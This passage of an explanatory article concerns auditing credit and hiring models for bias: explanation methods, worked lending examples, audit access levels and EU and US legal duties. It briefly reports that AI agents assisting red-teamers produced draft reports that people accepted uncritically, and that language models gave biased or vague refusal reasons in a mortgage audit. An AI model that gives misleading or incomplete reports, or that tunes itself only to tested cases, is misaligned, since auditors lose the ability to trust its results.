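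The tasks may explain much of the difference between these results and those on biased models. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A loan applicant's file doesn't show whether "low income" was the real reason for a refusal, or whether the model would have approved a man with the same income. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes from earlier studies that explanations based on the importance of inputs rarely help people rely on a model appropriately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

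### What helps readers

People are better at spotting faulty models when they know what to look for. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty models. Goyal and colleagues found something similar with loan applications. Between two rounds of applications, they told all participants that the model failed the 80% rule for approval rates, and told some which universities were associated with women.

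For the model that used university, learning about the outcome gap and the proxy without seeing explanations made participants more likely to call the model unfair, but hardly changed their decisions. When participants also saw explanations, they approved more women. They learned from the disclosures that there was a problem, and the explanations may have helped them see which predictions it affected. Practice could account for part of the change, because no group went through the second round without a disclosure. The explanations helped people act on an audit's findings, but someone first had to measure the outcome gap and identify the proxy.

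The benefits of experience are less clear. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP. The experts began with hypotheses about the data and consulted the plots selectively, while the novices followed the plots and risked relying on them too much. But the novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the data and model correctly, compared with 74.2% for the experts, perhaps because the novices had read the plots more thoroughly. With so few participants, the difference could easily be due to chance. In a bias audit, experts who start from hypotheses may overlook a bias that none of their hypotheses covers.

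Evidence that brief training helps is also weak. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians received a short introduction to reading explanations before a pilot study, and the researchers credit it with helping the clinicians understand the results. The clinicians trusted the model more when its explanations matched their medical knowledge. This trust is sensible when the model is sound, but it would also make them less likely to question a biased model whose explanations sound familiar.

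Giving readers something to compare with the model's answer may help more. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the language model's own guess was wrong, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a diagnostic tool in a clinic. The clinicians wanted to compare what the model had detected with what they had seen themselves, whereas the developers had assumed they wanted technical explanations of how the model worked.

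### From test cases to real audits

Most of these experiments asked people to decide a handful of individual cases. Auditors judge the model as a whole and can usually examine many more cases. To find the bias in the pneumonia model, for example, an auditor could compare its scores for patients over and under 80 who did not have pneumonia. The clinicians could not do that with six predictions. Their failure to spot the bias is good evidence against relying on individual users to catch it, but much weaker evidence about what a team of auditors would miss.

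The mix of cases is also artificial. Half of the predictions that clinicians saw came from biased models, and six of Schoeffer and colleagues' 14 recommendations were wrong. People may become less alert to errors if these are rarer in practice, but they may also learn a model's weaknesses over months of use. Other studies include no errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so it could not measure whether explanations made them more likely to accept bad advice.

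One recent experiment comes closer to an audit, although it tested AI assistants rather than explanations of a model. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people looked for faults in generative AI, both with and without help from AI agents. With the agents, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the agents' draft reports and assessments of the results with little change. If an agent overlooked a biased answer at that stage, the final report could easily have left it out too.

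## Where explanations fit in an audit, and the access they need

Suppose a lender's credit model uses income, debts, postcode and a dozen other inputs, but not group membership. An auditor has the model's decisions on 2,000 applicants from each of two groups and wants to know whether the model disadvantages one group, and why. Explanations help mainly with the why, so the auditor should examine the data and measure outcomes first.

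### Checking the target and measuring the gap

The lender's documents show that the model predicts default, and that branch staff decided when a late payment counted as a default. This discretion is a good reason to check the labels later, but it doesn't show that they are biased, or in which direction.

American lenders usually start their testing with a model's inputs, according to 35 interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). Before testing, they rate each model by risk, and the models that affect consumers most directly get the closest testing. Staff then ask whether each input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute. Many lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. Checking inputs one at a time catches obvious proxies but can miss combinations of weak ones. Lenders also test the outcomes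 of the riskiest models.

In this example, the model approves 56% of group a and 44% of group b. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 9 to 15 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 50 applicants per group, a standard test would need a gap of about 28 points to detect it four times out of five. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a test that finds no disparity can mean that none exists, that the test examined the wrong features or that the group was too small. The output looks the same in all three cases, so an auditor who finds no gap should report the smallest gap that the test could have detected.

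The auditor should also choose the measure before seeing the results. Amsterdam's first welfare model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. But 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing wrong, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city chose a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because investigations harm innocent people.

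### From a hypothesis to a confirmed cause

The auditor now computes interventional SHAP scores for all 4,000 applicants. Postcode accounts for 7 of the 12 points, income for 4 and everything else for 1. This suggests that the model gives group b lower scores because of where its members live, but the SHAP scores can't show what would happen if the postcodes changed. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) also tests for unfairness first, then uses a version of the partial dependence plot to look for the variables responsible. The auditor should also check that the explanations are about equally accurate for both groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* found significant differences by gender in the faithfulness of common attribution methods across five language models.

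To test the hypothesis, the auditor resubmits group b's applications, giving each one the postcode of a random applicant from group a. Approvals rise from 44% to 52%, and repeating the swap with new random postcodes gives nearly the same result. Postcode therefore strongly affects the model's decisions on group b. The 8-point rise needn't match SHAP's 7 points, because the two methods measure different things. The swap doesn't show that postcode is an unfair reason for refusal, or that the lender would approve an applicant who moved house.

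A test of the wrong input can fail unnoticed. Like the postcode swap, the diagnostic in KAISEN changes suspected proxies, shifting them towards the average of a reference group. On synthetic patient data, it correctly identified the source of the disparity in all 144 controlled cases. When Roy and colleagues applied it to the wrong columns, it missed, without warning, all 48 cases in which the model was responsible. If the lender's auditor had swapped length of employment and found no change, the result would have cleared only that input.

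Removing an input and retraining is a different test because it produces a new model. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) removed features from models of American mortgage data, refitted the models and still found significant disparities. This doesn't rule out that the removed features contributed to disparities in the original models, since retrained models can use other inputs in their place.

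### Tracing the cause, repairing it and measuring again

To find out why postcode predicts default in the lender's records, the auditor takes the payment histories of 1,000 borrowers from a neighbourhood where most residents belong to group a, and 1,000 from one where most belong to group b. The labels show 100 defaults in the first neighbourhood and 200 in the second, but about 200 loans in each were at least 90 days late. Staff had let half of the late payers in the first neighbourhood catch up without recording a default, and the model learned this difference in record-keeping.

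If the histories had confirmed the labels, the remaining question would be whether the lender may use postcode at all. Either way, the histories contain no information about applicants the lender refused.

The lender corrects the labels, retrains the model and tests it on 2,000 new applicants from each group.

| Test | Group a approved | Group b approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56% | 44% | 12 |
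| Original model, group b given group a's postcodes | 56% | 52% | 4 |
| Model retrained on corrected labels | 54% | 50% | 4 |

The confidence interval for the last gap runs from 1 to 7 points. Income may account for the gap, or there may be another fault, so the auditor repeats the steps.

Dropping postcode would have been a quicker repair, but there is evidence against it. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, asked technology companies to make several credit models less discriminatory. Two of the responses suggested dropping the features that diagnostic tools had linked to disparities. This did not significantly improve fairness, and it made the models much less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models did better, including on a new set of applicants with a different make-up. The researchers' own search added the gap between groups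 to the training objective:

$$\min_f\; \text{error}(f) + \lambda\,\text{gap}(f)$$

Varying $\lambda$ produces models with different combinations of accuracy and fairness. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a later summary of the project, expresses "cautious optimism" about such tools. In the example, however, a search that measured error against the staff's labels would have counted the corrected model as less accurate.

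Plausible repairs can also fail. In KAISEN's synthetic tests, setting a separate cutoff for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, but adjusting the scores so that predicted risks matched actual outcomes in each group reduced it in only 19. In Amsterdam, reweighting the data by nationality widened the gap in false positives between full-time parents and other applicants, and the bias by nationality later reversed in the live pilot. The second measurement should therefore cover groups the repair didn't target, and the auditor should repeat it once the model is in use.

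### When explanations and outcomes disagree

Explanations and outcomes sometimes show a disparity in the same direction. In Barach's census experiment, the protected inputs raised men's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered women's by 8.0, and men's selection rate was 17 percentage points higher than women's.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of an American online lender. The auditors had access to repayment records for 79,251 personal loans and every input to the lender's model. Race and gender were not among the inputs, so no list of the model's reasons could have named them. The lender had estimated borrowers' race and gender from their names and locations.

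The team compared the annual return on loans to each group. If interest rates match risk, returns should be similar. Comparing default rates would be less informative, because they can differ even when a lender applies one rule accurately to both groups. For example, if a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%, the accepted applicants might mostly have risks near 2% in one group and 8% in the other.

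Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Black borrowers and men had therefore paid less than their risk implied, relative to other groups. Coots and colleagues found that Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, which counts against the explanation that the lender had accepted lower returns from safer borrowers. A simulation also suggested that differences in how people shop for loans did not explain the gaps.

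The lender withheld its risk scores, so the team trained a model on the same inputs. That model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Actual interest rates supported this finding. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The evidence about the lender's own model is still indirect.

The team then added the estimates of race and gender to its model. An explanation of this second model could list both as reasons, which would look much worse, but its risk estimates matched actual defaults in every group. An auditor who judged the two models by their inputs would have preferred the one with the less accurate prices. The two models had nearly the same overall accuracy, with AUCs of 0.665 for the first and 0.667 for the second. American law forbids lenders to use the second model. It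 also would not be fairer by every standard, because approval rates for Black applicants would fall by 3 percentage points and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found another case of reassuring explanations in consumer credit. According to their SHAP values, models trained separately for each group used similar variables in similar ways. Giving each group its own model affected performance much less than biased data did.

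Reading the models' explanations added to the findings of *Hidden in the Reasons* (November 2026), an audit in which language models assessed real American mortgage applications. It found disparities in the models' stated reasons for refusal as well as in their decisions. The Llama models disproportionately cited collateral, even though loan-to-value ratios were identical. One of them also cited credit history, although the prompt contained no information about it. When told to avoid bias, a Qwen model gave applicants from minority neighbourhoods fewer specific reasons and more often answered "Other". Such reasons may not describe what caused the refusals, but they still matter because a vague reason gives an applicant little to act on.

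### Hiring tools that pass a pooled audit

The largest recent audit, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), didn't use explanations. The Stanford-led study analysed 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. The games contain no obvious demographic information, and the vendor tried to remove bias from every model.

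The vendor's researchers had earlier pooled all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the American four-fifths (80%) rule. The pooled selection rates in the new study also pass, at 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, the most selected group, which gives a ratio of 0.90.

But American guidelines apply the rule to each job. Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions separately, correcting for the number of tests. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% fell below four-fifths by a statistically significant margin. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. Equal selection rates at the affected positions would have meant about 11,500 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,300 more for Asian applicants.

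Pooling hides such gaps because they can cancel out. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people apply for a warehouse job and a finance job. The warehouse model selects 70% of Black and 50% of White applicants, and the finance model selects 50% of Black and 70% of White applicants. Both groups have a pooled selection rate of 60%, but the ratio of Black to White selection rates for the finance job is 0.71. Bana gives a similar example in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). The article misstates one result. The 26% figure refers to applications, while 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position.

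The vendor's models also tended to reject the same individuals, a pattern that comparing groups can't reveal. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce.

Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers could not determine how well applicants would have done the jobs or whether the vendor had a less discriminatory model available. Their results justify an investigation but don't prove that any employer broke the law. Explanations might show which games produced the gaps, but the researchers found the gaps by counting recommendations for each position.

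### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can rule one out. Black-box access also doesn't let an auditor study a model separately from any filters around it.

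With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. Internal activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell conservative from liberal users by the chatbot's activations, that would be stronger evidence against the fault than a set of sample answers. Credit audits will rarely produce such evidence, because income and postcode already carry information about an applicant's group, and a classifier will usually find it in the activations.

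| Access | What it adds to a credit audit | What it can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Paired tests, postcode swaps, LIME and KernelSHAP | Why postcode predicts default |
| Weights and activations | Gradients, probes, edits to the model's internals | Whether the labels are right |
| Training data | Checks of labels and missing groups, retraining on corrected data | How the deployed model behaves |
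| Documentation | What the label means, who recorded it, what the developer already tested | Whether the documents are accurate |

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum. Queries work on any type of model, show how the system behaves and carry fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, and the practical disagreement is about when an auditor needs more than that. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, recommends matching access to the scope of the audit while weighing intellectual property, security and privacy. An auditor may also need access from both the company that built the model and the company that uses it.

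Querying the lender's model was enough to measure the gap and test the postcode hypothesis, but finding the faulty labels required payment histories. Access to the weights would have saved some queries but would not have changed the finding. Training data and documentation are therefore more useful than weights when auditing this kind of model for bias. This may be different for a language model that reads CVs, because nobody can list everything in a CV that might affect the decision.

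### Confidentiality and security

Companies object that auditors with more access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. An auditor can run tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or develop them on a mock model and dataset before the company runs them on the real ones. Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditing offers precedents for confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest.

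Even with these safeguards, some internal outputs could let an outsider reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for companies to dispute particular requests. They argue that the remaining risk can be comparable to the risk from a company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They also accept that an auditor with full access can still do a poor job.

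Amsterdam is an example of remote access. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists at Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

Bommasani and colleagues worked under an agreement that protected company secrets but gave the vendor no veto over their research. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

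### Checking explanations that a company supplies

A company might offer an auditor finished explanations instead of access. The auditor has to check them, because whoever controls a model can supply reassuring explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how much data this check requires when the auditor receives only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people.

They treat an explanation as a simple rule $g_x$ that imitates the model $f$ within a region $R_x$ around the applicant $x$. The anchor about income and savings described earlier is one such rule. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

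$$L(x) = P\big(g_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\big)$$

The auditor wants to know how many explanations have an error above some tolerance. Checking one explanation requires decisions on other people in the same region. If the region contains a share $\lambda$ of the population, a sample of $n$ people includes $n\lambda$ people from the region on average. If the region contains one person in a million, a sample of 10,000 includes an average of 0.01 people from it, so the auditor can hardly ever check the explanation.

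Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share in the smallest region the explainer's locality, $\lambda$. They prove that the required sample grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$ in the worst case, and that a sample of about this order is enough.

The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs grows. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, one for each input, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. This limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 inputs, and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

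The spheres are artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchor explanations for tables with few inputs. Their framework also excludes SHAP, which doesn't define a region or a rule. Its greatest limitation for auditors is that it assumes they can't choose their own queries. An auditor who can query the model could create realistic applicants inside one region and submit them all. As with random pairs, about 300 are enough to expose an explanation that is wrong for 1% of such applicants. The proof is therefore a strong argument against accepting explanations without access to the model, but a weak one when auditors can query it.

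An explanation that passes this check isn't necessarily trustworthy. The rule about income and savings could be accurate throughout its region and still leave out that the lender would have approved the same applicant with a different postcode.

An auditor should independently compute every explanation that counts in the company's favour, such as a low attribution score for race or a counterfactual explanation that mentions only income. When a method requires access to the model's internals, the auditor can run their own code on the company's servers.

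The auditor can accept explanations from the company that count against it, such as a heavy weight on postcode, because a swap test will confirm or refute them. The auditor can also accept the formula of a readable model if recalculating a random sample of real decisions with it gives the same results.

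## What the law asks for: explanations and bias tests

Suppose the lender in the last example writes to a refused applicant that her income and postcode counted most against her. The letter may be accurate, and it may be all the law entitles her to. But it doesn't show her that the lender approves 56% of group a and 44% of group b, because nobody can calculate those rates from one case. A published table of approval rates would show her the gap, but not the reason for her refusal. Most laws on automated decisions require only one of these two kinds of information, so a company can meet a duty to explain without testing for bias.

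The table lists the main European and American duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's privacy law. The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the information | A method that could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | In force | The person concerned, on request | Counterfactual explanation |
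| AI Act, Article 10 | Applies from December 2027 | Regulators, on request | Checks of data and labels |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Applies from December 2027 | The company using the system | Error rates by group, guide to reading the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applies on paper, effect doubtful | The person affected, on request | Readable model or counterfactual explanation |
| US credit-denial notices | In force | The refused applicant | Attribution against a reference group |
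| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | The public | Counting selections by group |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies from January 2027 | The person affected | Plain description of the system's role |

### What the GDPR entitles a person to know

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too low. The dispute over how much the customer could learn about the assessment reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, as case C-203/22. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation of such an assessment must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

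The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (quoted from the judgment in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and a complex formula alone would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The judgment suggests that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as "we would have approved you with 3,000 more in income".

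The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an unfaithful explanation, but a faithful one can still fail to reveal bias. The lender described earlier, which adds 5 points for members of group a, could truthfully give the income explanation and never mention group. The explanation would reveal a proxy such as postcode only if the company chose to vary it. Label bias would stay hidden in any case, because the ruling concerns how the company used this person's data, not whether past borrowers' outcomes were recorded correctly.

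A company can't refuse to explain a credit score just by claiming a trade secret. It must submit the claim to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, as MLex reports in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A judge may therefore see information that the applicant doesn't.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court read this condition broadly. A credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A score that a loan officer treats as one consideration among many may fall outside the right. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that a proposal to amend the GDPR, which could change these rules, was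 still before the European Parliament.

### Data and instructions under the AI Act

Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, although developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that starts using a commercial credit model in 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years if the model's design doesn't change significantly.

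Article 10 contains the only duty in the table aimed directly at labels. It requires developers to document where their data came from and how people labelled them, and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any biases they find. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is for. A developer of the hospital model would have had to state the assumption that cost measured medical need, which turned out to be wrong.

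No explanation of the finished model can fulfil this duty. The developer has to check the labels and look for missing groups. Correlations between the inputs and group membership can reveal proxies, but shortcuts are harder to find this way. For example, a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray looks harmless until somebody tests whether a model uses it. A developer could also record a bad assumption and judge it acceptable, and applicants can't ask for the documents, although regulators can.

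CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have drafted a standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283. Once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers, but a draft carries no such presumption. Even a finished standard could only require a developer to check whether a label suits its purpose.

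Developers often need to know people's ethnicity or religion to test for bias, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 regulation added Article 4a, already in force, which allows their use for detecting and correcting bias under strict conditions. Developers may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Companies that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, have the same permission, but the article does not require them to test. It also forbids giving other parties access to the data. Read literally, this could stop outside auditors from receiving the data, and they would have to send tests for the company to run, as journalists did in Amsterdam.

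Article 13 requires the developer to make a system transparent enough for the company that buys it to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Error rates by group would meet the last requirement but wouldn't reveal biased labels. The instructions have to mention a shortcut only if the developer has found it.

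### A right to explanation that may have to wait

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company or public body bases a decision on a high-risk system and that decision has significant adverse effects on them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that a human helped make. For a points system, the company could show the applicant's points and the cutoff. For a model that is harder to interpret, it might combine a counterfactual explanation with an account of what the loan officer added.

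The 2026 regulation did not amend or explicitly postpone Article 86, so its original date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems appears to cover the whole act. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 therefore has a much safer claim under the GDPR. Once Article 86 takes full effect, an explanation under it, like other individual explanations, may show that postcode mattered but not how often postcode changes decisions for each group.

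### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives lenders 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must give the main reasons for a refusal, and they must relate to factors it actually used. "You did not reach the required score" is not an acceptable reason. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

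The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways of choosing reasons for a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants at or just above the cutoff. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons:

$$d_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the applicant's points on factor $j$ and $\bar{s}_j$ is the average in the reference group. Suppose the cutoff is 75 points and a refused applicant has 53.

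| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, near cutoff | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Debts | 15 | 24 | 9 | 25 | 10 |
| Postcode | 8 | 16 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Time in job | 10 | 13 | 3 | 12 | 2 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces income and debts, and the second produces debts and postcode. Both lists describe the same model correctly, but only the second includes postcode, the proxy. The first method is a feature attribution. For a model that adds up points, each shortfall from the average of all applicants is the interventional SHAP score with its sign reversed. The commentary also permits other methods that give substantially similar results, so a lender with a more complex model may use SHAP itself. The stated reasons then have the weaknesses of SHAP scores described earlier.

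A person who receives a single notice cannot detect a disparity between groups. A regulator who collected thousands of notices could compare the reasons given to different groups, but would learn more by comparing the decisions too. The notices would not reveal biased labels, because "past defaults in your area" could be an accurate reason even if staff had recorded those defaults unevenly.

The act prohibits discrimination but does not require every lender to test for bias. Regulation B makes testing harder because it generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race outside mortgage lending, so the online lender in the audit by Coots and colleagues had to estimate it. Federal pressure to test has also weakened. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group, even without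 proof of intent.

### Counting selections in New York

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses, but it doesn't have to explain a rejection.

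The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{selection rate of group } g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 60 White men, 54 White women, 54 Black men and 42 Black women. Men's selection rate is 57% and women's is 48%, so the impact ratio for women is 48/57, or 0.84. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.84. Both ratios pass the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, but the ratio for Black women is 42/60, or 0.70, which would fail. The city requires the employer to publish all three ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 has still complied with the audit requirement.

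For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss differences between groups near the employer's real cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group score above the median, and the employer interviews the top 20, of whom 15 are men and 5 are women. The official ratio is 1, while the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33. The city's rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers in some cases, which can hide gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics study showed.

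Auditors can comply without using any interpretability method. A proxy or shortcut that lowers one group's selection rate can produce a low ratio, but the auditor doesn't have to find the cause. Label bias can also appear as an unexplained gap. A model can have an acceptable ratio even if its target was badly chosen. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that begins after an organisation has chosen what to predict may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the target and what alternatives they considered.

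Compliance appears to be low. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only some tools. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

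Enforcement has been weak too. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right office.

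### Colorado's change of direction

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, as Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* reports, and the state replaced it in May. The new law imposes no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

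Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and education. If an automated system materially influenced a decision against someone, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask for the system's name and developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. A lender that already sends a federal credit-denial notice doesn't need to send a second notice if the first also meets Colorado's requirements.

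Under the law, a person affected by a decision can ask for a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by someone with the authority to overturn it. The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, and feature attribution would be a natural tool for identifying them. The law doesn't expressly entitle the person affected to see those factors.

People can also correct factual errors in their own data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could have a wrongly recorded missed payment removed from her file, but she could not use this right to correct the labels of the thousands of past borrowers in the lender's training data. Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about the categories of training data and any known limitations. This could reveal that a population is missing from the data, but the law doesn't require anyone to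 look for unknown limitations.

Discrimination remains illegal under other state laws, and complying with the new law is no defence, so companies still have good reason to test for bias. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law's duties, and businesses are still arguing over how much the notices it requires must contain. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the attorney general's October draft goes beyond the statute. A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

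### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

A person who receives an explanation may want to use it in court. In EU discrimination law, claimants must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, known as a prima facie case. The burden of proof then shifts to the company. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether post hoc explanations can meet the legal definitions at this first stage. They argue that these methods "cannot guarantee the insights they generate" and should not be the only means of ensuring fair outcomes.

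Legally, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. To show this, a claimant has to compare groups. An attribution score of −0.30 for postcode describes one person's result and doesn't compare groups. As the earlier district example showed, interventional scores don't change with the size of the gap between groups.

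Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a person in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as race. The claimant therefore needs a comparator, real or hypothetical, which LIME and SHAP don't supply. A paired test matches the legal question much more closely. If a lender's model refuses an application but approves the same application with only the recorded race changed, a court can check both decisions.

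Explanations can still help at this stage, because a prima facie case requires only facts that support a presumption, and the method that produces them need not be infallible. A non-zero interventional SHAP score for race, beyond sampling error, shows that the model's output depends on race for some inputs, and a court could reasonably ask the company to account for that. Explanations can also identify the neutral rule that an indirect discrimination claim has to challenge, so a claimant who learns that postcode drove the refusal knows which statistics to look for.

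The EU Court of Justice dealt with a proxy for ethnic origin in a 2015 case known as CHEZ. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, though it normally placed them at 1.7 metres. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, and could otherwise be indirect discrimination. An explanation of a model could similarly show that it relies heavily on postcode, but not why the developer chose that input.

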